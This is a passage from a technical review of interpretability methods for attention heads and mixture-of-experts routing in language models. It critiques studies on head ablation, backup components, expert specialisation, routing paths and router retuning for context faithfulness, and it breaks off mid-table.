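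Their method borrows from compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero. Each evaluation switches off a random subset of heads and records accuracy on 100 problems. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in evaluation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the accuracy. The method finds the effects $x$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

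where $m$ is the number of evaluations and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term makes the estimated effects fit the measurements, and the second pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones that the task needs. The calculation assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Drawing the subsets so that every head is off about equally often made the estimates more stable.

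The next table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after Bair and colleagues switched off the five heads that each search found.

| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, one head at a time | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Single pass through all heads | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random subsets | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The 40.6-point fall reported earlier is the average over several runs of the random-subset search. Switching off five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Switching off the identified heads also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a set of arithmetic problems not used to identify them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 60.5 points.

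The method saves fewer evaluations than the table suggests. Bair and colleagues advise trying three numbers of subsets and three subset sizes for each task, then keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method still saves evaluations if a researcher already knows which settings work.

The small effect on general tests also needs a qualification. Bair and colleagues filtered out a few "universal" heads whose removal damages almost everything. Removing one of these, in Llama-3.1-8B's second layer, lowered mathematics accuracy by 81.3 points and general accuracy by 37.9. The model needs this head for mathematics more than it needs any of the mathematics-specific heads. The filtered list therefore contains only heads that the model needs for mathematics and mostly doesn't need for other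 tasks, which is a narrower criterion than responsibility for mathematics.

The searches agree mainly on the most important heads. With 100 evaluations, the random-subset search recovered on average half of the top two heads found by the single pass and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 evaluations, it recovered two-thirds of the top two and about a quarter of the top ten. Two heads together accounted for a fall of about 35 points, and earlier work had independently found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The other three heads on a list of five are much less certain.

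A head can also be necessary for a test without having anything to do with its subject. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to chance on both MMLU and a test of hazardous scientific knowledge, while results on other general tests hardly changed. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head handles the format the two tests share, multiple-choice questions about knowledge. If all the questions in a test of context faithfulness share a format, a search for the heads behind context faithfulness could likewise pick out a head that handles the format instead.

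Yan and colleagues search for sets of components directly. They give each component a value $m_i$ and replace its output with

$$(1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

where $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would compute in the current run and $h'_i$ is its saved output from the other prompt. At 0 the component works normally, and at 1 it is fully patched. The values form a learned mask, so the method is not free of training even though the model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent fits the mask to maximise the effect on a chosen measure, with a penalty that keeps the set of patched components small. In GPT2-medium, on a test of gender bias, this took 1/229 of the time of a repeated one-at-a-time search and had nearly as large an effect. It was also 1.76 times as fast as ranking components by their separate effects, and found a better set.

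Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), by contrast, requires no search. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent a concept as a vector $v_c$ in the residual stream, for example the average difference between the stream on prompts that involve the concept and on prompts that don't. A head's score is the cosine of the angle between this vector and the head's output $a_h(p)$, averaged over a set $D$ of prompts that involve the concept:

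$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D}\cos\big(a_h(p),\, v_c\big)$$

One forward pass per prompt is enough to score every head, without labelled answers. However, the score measures similarity and involves no intervention. It ignores the size of a head's output, so a head that adds almost nothing can score near 1 if its output points in the right direction. It also misses any head that affects the concept only through later components, such as one that finds the relevant word in a document for another head to copy.

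Su and colleagues therefore test the selected heads by scaling their outputs. For French, they took the five highest-scoring of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, and multiplied their outputs by −1. On 3,188 questions in French, the share of replies in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. This shows that the heads can control the language of the reply, but not that the model needs them to write French, because multiplying by −1 reverses a head's contribution instead of removing it. Setting the outputs to zero would test this need more directly.

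### When other components make up the difference

The main objection to removing components one at a time is that the model may have backups, like experts A and B in the toy layer. Some backups may do nothing until another component fails, in which case the model also behaves differently under ablation than in normal use.

The problem appears to get worse with model size. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) examined one behaviour in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The effect of ablating a single head was up to 58 times weaker at 72 billion parameters, and ablation missed heads that interchange tests identified. These tests, a form of activation patching, swap a head's activity between prompts. The paper concludes that only interchange is reliable at large scale.

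According to the paper, a job that one head does in a small model is spread over a band of heads in a large one, though backups are another possible explanation for the change. If 58 heads share a job equally and their effects add up, removing one reduces the total effect by 1/58, even though no other head compensates for it. A weak effect from a single ablation could therefore mean that the component does nothing, has a backup, or does a small share of a large job.

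An interchange can reveal effects that an ablation hides, because it supplies wrong information instead of none. Suppose heads A and B each add 1 to the margin in favour of the document's answer. Removing A lowers the margin from 2 to 1, and the answer stays the same. Replacing A's output with the one it produces on a document with a different answer might make A contribute −1, which lowers the margin to 0. A backup that responds to a missing signal may also fail to respond to one that is present but wrong. Interchange can still miss duplicates, because B continues to support the right answer and may be enough to preserve it.

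Removing components together is the more direct solution, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost 19 million pairs of experts. Repeatedly testing one component at a time doesn't help with exact duplicates, because removing either one has no effect while the other is still on.

Switching off random subsets of heads is unlikely to reveal duplicates such as A and B. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues switch off 2% of heads in each of 100 evaluations. If the draws are independent, any given pair is off together in about 0.04% of evaluations, so the search will almost certainly never test A and B together. Larger subsets would test more pairs, but switching off too many heads damages the model so much that the individual effects disappear. Yan and colleagues' method is better suited to duplicates because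 it can turn both heads partly down at once, and each then begins to matter.

Experts can also compensate for one another, and CEI would then give them all low scores. The closest available evidence comes from *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked the ten most important experts for geography questions. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's list of predictions. It fell by 76% in OLMoE but by only 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE, which also has shared experts. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy from the shared experts and to Qwen1.5-MoE's greater depth (24 layers against 16).

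Another experiment suggests that the shared and routed experts do different jobs, and that the model needs both. Normally, Qwen1.5-MoE had the correct answer among its top ten predictions 85% of the time. With only the shared experts and the highest-ranked routed expert running, the figure was 82%. It fell to 3% with the shared experts alone, and to zero with the highest-ranked routed expert alone. When the shared experts ran with the second-ranked routed expert instead of the highest-ranked one, it was 4%.

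## Whether routing frequency shows what an expert does

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the router's top-ranked expert for a token mattered far more than its second-ranked one. But the router ranks experts separately for each token, while counting methods average over many tokens. Those averages may not predict the effect of removing an expert, and an expert may not have a single role that counting could identify.

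### Frequency and importance

Engmann and colleagues tested whether averages predict the effect of removal. For every expert in the layers they studied in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they computed four statistics on Wikipedia text: how often the expert runs, the average weight it gets when it runs, the average size of its activation, and how much that activation varies. They then sampled 200 tokens for each statistic at each of five layers per model. On each token, they removed the running expert with the highest value and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same for the running expert with the lowest value. If a statistic tracks importance, removing the high-scoring expert should do more damage. They measured the effect as

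$$d = \frac{\text{mean of }(\Delta\ell_{\text{high}} - \Delta\ell_{\text{low}})}{\text{standard deviation of }(\Delta\ell_{\text{high}} - \Delta\ell_{\text{low}})}$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the rise in loss.

Four statistics, five layers and three models give 60 comparisons, of which about three would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 0.25% and required each result to pass a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 comparisons met both requirements, and $d$ stayed below 0.23 in every one. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the high-scoring expert did more damage on only 59% of tokens.

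As a control, they ranked the running experts by the weight the router gave them on that particular token. This ranking predicted importance only in OLMoE's last layer, where $d$ was 0.231. They argue that 200 tokens are therefore enough to detect a real effect, so a small sample doesn't explain why the averages failed. The contrast between the control and the averages is weaker than it looks, because the control result missed the threshold of 0.01 that they set for their second test, with p = 0.019. They rejected a nearly identical result for one of the averages, a $d$ of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, because it also missed that threshold, with p = 0.036.

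The averages may also carry a faint signal. Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, including 14 of the 15 for the size of an expert's activation (mean about 0.065) and 10 of the 15 for selection frequency (mean about 0.03). Testing each layer separately could easily miss effects this small. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no average has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero. A signal this weak would still be of little use for picking out experts.

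In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with a higher average routing weight also move the residual stream further, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 across the five layers measured. But how far an expert moves the stream is only loosely related to its effect on the model's final scores, with a correlation of 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others. Later layers seem to absorb many of the changes. In OLMoE, removing seven of the eight running experts barely raised the average loss in most of the layers tested, so almost any rule for choosing which experts to delete would look safe there.

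The audit measures damage per token, but an expert can also be important for its total effect over a text. Suppose one expert runs on 20% of tokens and another on 2%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.01 on the tokens where it runs. Frequency then doesn't predict the damage per token, but deleting the first expert raises the total loss over the whole text by ten times as much. Engmann and colleagues removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning deletes experts at every position and then retrains the model to recover. Their result therefore doesn't show that pruning by frequency fails. They also leave open whether averages predict better in models with less redundancy, such as Mixtral.

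They also did not test contrastive scores such as the risk difference. All four statistics describe general text, and the outcome was general prediction loss. An expert that runs more often when a document is present could matter for using the document without standing out on those statistics or on that loss. A direct test would rank the experts that run on each question by risk difference, remove the highest and the lowest in turn, and compare the effects on the margin between the document's answer and the memorised one. The nearest evidence, from *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026), is discouraging, because experts picked by routing statistics did not reliably predict the direction in the model's activity that controls a behaviour.

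### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that routing patterns reflect how a model arranges its hidden states, the vectors that enter the router, and not necessarily a division of subjects among experts. A router multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $P$ to get its scores. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

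$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

so two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that concentrates on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and pairs of tokens from five models fit it. They describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the bound supports only sufficiency. Two different states can also get similar scores if they differ in directions that $P$ ignores, and their own plots include such pairs.

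The paper also offers an explanation of how load balancing can suppress specialisation. Each hidden state in a batch is a sum, $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is the part specific to token $i$. In a simplified model, a router that balances the batch must give $\mu$ the same score for every expert, so $\mu$ does not affect which experts are chosen. If every text in a batch consisted of a document and a question, whatever those texts had in common would be part of $\mu$, and balancing would push the router to ignore it. This would explain why experts specialised less when Qiu and colleagues computed the balance over only a few sequences.

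The routers of trained models partly fit this account. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss, the router suppresses the shared direction in deep layers. There is no sign of this suppression in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing patterns are often hard to interpret. When different models solved the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. Prompts with different meanings could activate nearly the same experts while the model processed them, then different experts once it began to answer. This is another reason to doubt counts of expert use taken only from a question's tokens, which Fayyaz and colleagues use for context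 faithfulness.

Experts can still specialise on this account. If the hidden states of legal text lie close together, the router sends them to the same experts, which then get more training on legal text and may become better at it. Routing also depends on the router itself. Yoon and colleagues changed the last layer's choice of experts by retraining only its router, while the hidden states entering the router stayed the same. But a difference in routing between two sets of prompts shows first of all that their hidden states differ, and they can differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

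### One expert, many subjects

Text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) call these narrow categories micro-domains and ask whether the ones that share an expert are related. If they are, an expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery, and a researcher could call it a medical expert. Their superposed specialisation hypothesis is that an expert instead handles unrelated micro-domains. One expert in their results responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices.

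They give two reasons to expect this. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, because the expert seldom has to process both at once. Load balancing over small batches also tends to scatter related micro-domains across experts.

Lasy and colleagues tested the hypothesis with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. They used a language model to describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent domain would have all 20 features in one cluster, while features assigned at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters.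 Each expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE.

These experts don't each handle a single narrow subject, but the figures don't show how their work is divided among subjects. The count gives every feature equal weight, so an expert could span 11 clusters even if one feature accounted for 80% of its selections. The 50 clusters may also split a broad field such as medicine into several parts. Descriptions of the input also can't show whether an expert performs the same operation, such as completing a list, in both recipes and code. Lasy and colleagues regard whether experts share operations across subjects in this way as an open question.

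RouterInterp uses the features to write a longer explanation of each expert. It takes 45 features per expert, shows a language model passages where a feature is active and the expert either runs or doesn't, and has it write one description that covers all the cases. A second language model uses the description to predict whether the expert runs on new passages. The predictions are scored by F1, which combines the share of the expert's passages that the model picks out with the share of its picks that are right. The average F1 was 0.49 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 in OLMoE. Looking up the 100 words that most often accompany each expert gave 0.30 and 0.34. Describing several subjects therefore predicts routing better than word counts do, but leaves much of it unexplained.

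### Experts as task specialists

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude instead that an expert usually performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages with the highest peak value of $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, the length of the expert's output multiplied by its router weight. This measures how far the expert moves the residual stream, which a count of selections does not. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these passages and the words the expert promoted most. They then used the model again to test the label on 10 passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts were. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

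Those scores are not comparable with RouterInterp's. Lasy and colleagues point out that answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are, as in their own test. They also note that RouterInterp took its positive passages from those on which the expert was most active. When they used RouterInterp's labelling method under their own conditions, F1 was 0.38 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

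Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labelled experts contribute to predicting the words their labels imply. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated 20 sentences, each with a trigger word on which the expert should run and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". They ranked the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score. The labelled expert was usually in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it didn't run at all in 80% of cases.

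OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight may show little more than that the expert ran. The 80% figure is also unremarkable, because an expert picked at random would be idle on 87.5% of tokens. The difference between the two kinds of sentence is stronger evidence, because it shows that a label can predict when its expert will run. Herbst and colleagues use the term "causal attribution" for their method, which measures contributions during an ordinary run without removing anything and leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

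They also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how far each expert departs from its layer's average, both in the words it receives and in the words it promotes. In OLMoE's late layers, specialisation in the promoted words rose sharply, most of all with 5,000 clusters. Part of the effect of using more clusters comes from the measure itself, because splitting a cluster can raise the score but never lower it. Still, an expert can receive words from many subjects and promote only a narrow range of words, and counting how often it is selected for each subject would not reveal this.

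Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues can both be right about the same expert. Lasy and colleagues study the full range of inputs the router sends to an expert, while Herbst and colleagues label what the expert does where it acts most strongly. An expert might run on both recipes and source code but act most strongly when closing a bracket in either. The two studies conflict over whether one short label covers most of an expert's work. The low scores on ordinary passages suggest that it often doesn't, and Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic (limited to a single concept). The geometry account is compatible with both studies because it concerns how tokens reach an expert, not what the expert computes.

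Evidence about the inside of an expert doesn't settle whether routing frequency shows what the expert does. Across 12 models, Herbst and colleagues found that the best single neuron in an MoE expert identified concepts such as parts of speech more accurately than the best single neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer, although the MoE models had many more experts to search. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that sparser models are more monosemantic. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert can keep its features separate in its weights even if the router sends it unrelated subjects.

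Making experts very small doesn't guarantee that each has a single role either. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a model with 1,024 experts per layer, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes in one direction. Judging by the words they promote, about 15% of the experts were clear specialists and 65% mixed several concepts to a moderate degree. Some experts still had selective effects. Blocking one lowered the probability of time-related words by about 34% on suitable prompts, while blocking a random expert changed nothing.

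An expert named after a behaviour that attribution links it to may also do other work. Lasy and colleagues observe that when switching off a set of experts changes a behaviour, this shows that those experts contribute to it, but doesn't rule out other functions. An expert may be necessary for context faithfulness even though most of what it does has nothing to do with documents.

### Paths through several layers

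If single experts have mixed roles, a sequence of experts might have a clearer one. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the top-ranked expert for each token at nine consecutive layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens that followed the same path through all nine layers usually had related meanings, even across languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea.

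With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, so an exact match is a very strict condition. Almost any division of text that fine would produce coherent groups. Matching by path does something more specific, however, because it puts different words with similar functions together. To find out why, Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

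$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad R^{\top} h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Here $R$ is the router's weight matrix, so the blind part can't affect the scores in that layer. Grouping tokens by the visible part across the same layers gave an average of 4.3 different tokens in a sample of ten from a group. Grouping by the blind part gave 1.1, so nearly every group consisted of one repeated token. In the middle layers, the router largely ignores a token's identity, language and position.

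Information can predict routing well without causing it. A classifier given only the blind part could predict the current layer's top expert about 67% of the time, although that part has no influence on the choice.

Ye and colleagues observed paths without changing them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran example words through the model and built the target path from the expert that ranked first most often at each layer. They then added a constant to each target expert's router score so that the router would select it, and compared the result with that of giving a random path the same boost.

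Changing the routing path had a large effect on the format of the generated text but hardly changed its topic. The model normally follows a colon in Python code with the name of a data type. When Athmaram and colleagues forced it onto the path for colons in clock times, digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output, compared with 1.8% on a random path. To test topic, they built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%, roughly seven times the level on a random path. They suggest that format persists because each digit makes another digit more likely. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%.

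These results suggest that routing frequency is a limited guide to what an expert does. Random experts that run as often as the religion experts did not reproduce the effect, so the effect depends on which experts run. But of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly, and law responded weakly. Promoting the path for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. So an expert that often runs on a topic's words doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to write about that topic.

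The boost also gave experts unusually large weights, about 0.96 compared with about 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weights to 0.42 before the usual rescaling, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The results in other models were mixed. In OLMoE, steering onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits only after the researchers corrected for the extra weight, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering onto the religion path produced no more religious words than steering onto a random path.

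Forcing a path tests whether it can produce an effect, but not whether the model needs it in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues began to test this need by removing, at one layer, one target expert that the router had selected without forcing. This did not reliably lower the probability of the expected words more than removing a similar expert outside the path. The model may have compensated for the missing expert, and they have not yet tried removing a whole path.

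### What drives the router's choice

An expert's selection has causes of its own, which a count doesn't show. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, trace them by dividing a router's score among earlier components. The vector entering the router is a rescaled sum of the token's initial embedding, the outputs of the attention layers so far and the outputs of the earlier MoE layers. Since the score is a linear function of that vector, it divides in the same way:

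$$s_n = g_n \cdot \tilde{x}_0 + \sum_c g_n \cdot \tilde{a}_c + \sum_c g_n \cdot \tilde{m}_c$$

Here $s_n$ is the score of expert $n$, $g_n$ is that expert's row of router weights, and $\tilde{x}_0$, $\tilde{a}_c$ and $\tilde{m}_c$ are the rescaled embedding, attention outputs and MoE outputs. A component that adds 2 to every expert's score has no effect on routing, but one that adds 1 to a single expert's score may change which experts are chosen. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts. They can also divide an attention layer's share among its heads and an MoE layer's share among its experts.

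In four models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoE layers usually had more influence on later routing than attention layers did, except near the start of the network. The token's embedding mattered most in the first two layers, and its influence then fell quickly. In OLMoE, one expert in each of two early layers had an unusually strong effect on routing in many later layers.

An expert in a late layer may therefore be selected often because of an earlier expert's output. Suppose an early expert responds to the word "Document" and its output raises the scores of five later experts. All five will have a high risk difference, even if none of them helps the model use the document. The decomposition could find such cases by tracing the difference in each expert's score back to its source.

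The method credits whichever component wrote directly to the residual stream, so an expert that only amplifies information from an attention head gets credit for the amplified part. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used passages of only 32 tokens. When a question follows a long document, attention has to carry information much further, so it may influence routing more than these measurements suggest.

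## Whether training the selector finds components or changes the model

Counting a router's choices can mislead, because those choices have many causes. Router Lens retrains the router before counting, which is meant to remove one of those causes, load balancing. But retraining also produces a different model, and findings about that model explain the original only if the two work in the same way.

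### The circularity objection

Router Lens labels an expert context-faithful if the retuned router selects it often. The router learned to do so because selecting that expert lowered the loss on document questions during retuning. Bai and colleagues then masked the labelled experts in the retuned model, and accuracy fell. The objection is that some fall was almost inevitable, because retuning had made the model depend on those experts. The original model might not use them when it answers from a document.

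In the toy layer with experts A to D, for example, retuning makes the router select A and C instead of A and B. Removing C from the retuned layer then lowers the margin from 2 to 1 if A takes over C's weight. This test doesn't reveal that C never ran in the original layer, where removing it changes nothing.

Retuning changed none of the experts, so each could already do whatever it does in the retuned model, but this doesn't show that any expert was already good at using documents. When the routers of all layers change together, different experts in layers 1 to 9 write the residual stream that an expert in layer 10 receives, and that expert may never have received such inputs in the original model. There are also many combinations to search, since OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, which allows about 4.4 billion sets for each token in each layer. Training could find a combination that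 performs a computation no single expert performs and the original model never ran.

The single-layer experiments by Bai and colleagues partly address the point about inputs. Retuning the router in one early layer improved OLMoE, even though every other router kept its original weights. MiniCPM gained almost nothing this way, so its improvement seems to require changing routers together.

The objection also has less force if "context-faithful" means only that running an expert would help, because it then doesn't matter that the original model seldom runs it. But masking is the wrong test of this weaker claim. A researcher would instead force the expert on in the original model, leave the rest of the routing unchanged, and see whether faithful answers become more common.

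### Answer format

Retuning may also have taught the routers to favour the short answers that the test accepts. Bai and colleagues prompted the models for "the correct answer" but not for a short one, and used the instruction-following or chat versions of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral, which often reply in full sentences. Before retuning, OLMoE scored far higher by F1, which gives credit for overlapping words, than by exact match. Retuning narrowed the gap on all five datasets, from 22.8 to 7.6 points on SQuAD and from 12.4 to 1.4 on NQ-Swap.

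F1 also penalises full sentences. Suppose the document's answer is "1964" and the model replies, "The film was released in 1964." Standard scoring ignores "the", so one of five words matches. Precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

A completely faithful reply can score 0 by exact match and 0.33 by F1 if it includes words beyond the reference answer. A model that learned only to drop those words would raise both scores to 1.

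A judge that scores answers by their meaning would avoid most of this problem. Bai and colleagues used one, the language model Qwen3-32B, but only to score OLMoE models whose experts or full weights they had fine-tuned. They report no such scores for the untuned model or the one with retuned routers, which are the two that need comparing here.

Their summarisation results also suggest that router tuning taught the models format. The task, Gigaword, asks for a headline-like summary of a short text. BLEU measures how much of the model's output matches the reference, so it penalises extra words. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers. After router tuning, OLMoE's BLEU rose from 1.9 to 15.9, while its METEOR rose only from 35.5 to 38.0. MiniCPM's BLEU rose from 1.8 to 11.6, while its METEOR fell slightly, from 35.6 to 34.8. The untuned models apparently covered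 the reference about as well as the tuned ones but wrote too much. Router tuning is also likely to affect format because Athmaram and colleagues found that forcing tokens onto a different path changed the output's format far more than its topic.

A change in answer format probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If the router had learned only to answer briefly, the model would still give a brief memorised answer wherever the original model relied on its memory rather than the document. Retuned OLMoE gave the document's answer on 76.4% of NQ-Swap questions and on every CounterFact question. Format alone could explain the CounterFact result only if the original model already relied on the false document for every question.

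However, context-aware decoding achieves some of this faithfulness without training, by boosting words that become more likely when the model is given the document. In tests by Bai and colleagues, it raised OLMoE's exact match on NQ-Swap from 28.1 to 55.9, which is 58% of the gain from router tuning. The original routing can therefore support faithful answers on more than half of the questions. The other 20 points of router tuning's gain could come from selecting better experts, giving shorter answers, or both.

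### One set of experts or several

In Bai and colleagues' map, the patterns of expert use formed a separate cluster for each dataset. If a fixed group of experts handled documents, prompts from different datasets should use that group in similar ways. The separate clusters don't rule out a shared group, because this kind of map keeps similar prompts together but shows little about how far apart the clusters are. Small differences in document style could separate them.

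Comparing the lists of chosen experts would be more informative. Router Lens picks 8 of OLMoE's 64 experts in each layer, so two random lists would share one expert per layer on average. If the lists from SQuAD and NQ-Swap shared six per layer, that would suggest the two datasets rely on a common group, as long as the original router's lists for the same datasets shared fewer. Otherwise the overlap might consist of experts that run on every input. Bai and colleagues don't report these overlaps.

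They respond to the worry about separate clusters with evidence that routers retuned on one dataset also improved results on the others. Both the clusters and the transfer could occur if the routers learned a general rule that picks different experts for different kinds of text. In that case, faithfulness would be a property of the routing rule, and labelling particular experts as context-faithful would be misleading. All five datasets call for short answers, so the routers may have transferred only a tendency to be brief. A test that requires long answers about altered documents would check this.

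### Better expert sets in the unmodified model

Yoon and colleagues' comparison isn't circular, because they ran alternative sets of experts inside the frozen model. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and three other models, two of them retuned by Bai and colleagues, on the same set of difficult mathematics problems. The table covers hard tokens in the last layer, where the alternatives on average gave the correct continuation a probability of one half or less.

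| Model | Hard tokens | Router's set was best of 33 | Router's set was in the top ten | Gain from the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |

A set chosen at random would be the best on 3% of tokens and in the top ten on 30%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that routers are uninformative on hard tokens, but that is too strong for OLMoE, whose router reached the top ten about twice as often as chance. Even in Qwen3, the router's set was seldom the best but came sixth to tenth on 26% of hard tokens, against 15% by chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's choice, so some will do much better and others much worse, and the router's choice will tend to fall between them.

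Better sets also existed earlier in the network. In Qwen3, the best set raised the probability of the correct continuation by 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle layer. Yoon and colleagues suggest the gain is larger in the last layer because no later router can correct an error made there.

To retrain the last layer's router, they used a method called Expert Preference Optimization. It considers only tokens on which the model gives the correct continuation a probability below about 90%. If the best sampled set, $r^+$, beats the router's current set, $r^-$, training minimises

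$$\ell = -\Delta \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities that the trained router gives to the experts in set $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same product for the original router. $\Delta$ is the difference in loss between the two sets, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The probabilities of experts in both sets cancel out, so in the toy layer, if $r^-$ is A and B and $r^+$ is A and C, the update raises C's score relative to B's and leaves A's unchanged. Ordinary training can't make this comparison on a token where C doesn't run.

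The test used 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 30 from HMMT, another mathematics competition. Each model produced 160 solutions per problem, from which Yoon and colleagues calculated pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* solutions is right:

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions and $c$ is the number of correct ones. If 8 of the 160 are correct, pass@10 is about 41%. The small gain from retraining appeared at most values of *K* in both retrained models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The published error bands account for variation between solutions to the same problems but not for the choice of problems, so the gain is less certain on other mathematics.

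The reason for the gain is also unclear. On solutions that the original model had written, the updated router's set was more often the best of 33 on the hardest tokens. But the average probability of the correct continuation on those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best set widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The comparison isn't exact, because changing the router also changes which tokens count as hardest, but it doesn't show that the router chose better where the choice mattered most. The update might instead have made the solutions more varied, which can raise pass@K by giving the model more distinct chances to succeed. Training another router towards randomly chosen sets would test this.

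The study supports one premise of Router Lens, that an unmodified model contains useful sets of experts that its router doesn't select. But it concerns mathematics, and finding a set that helps on one token doesn't identify an expert that helps with a whole behaviour.

### Fine-tuning the chosen experts

If retuning the router finds the right experts, those experts should also be good ones to train. Bai and colleagues tested this with context-faithful expert fine-tuning (CEFT), which runs Router Lens and then trains only the experts it selects. They compared CEFT with expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), which chooses experts using the original router. The table shows CEFT's exact-match score minus ESFT's.

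| Model | SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA | NQ-Swap | ConfiQA |
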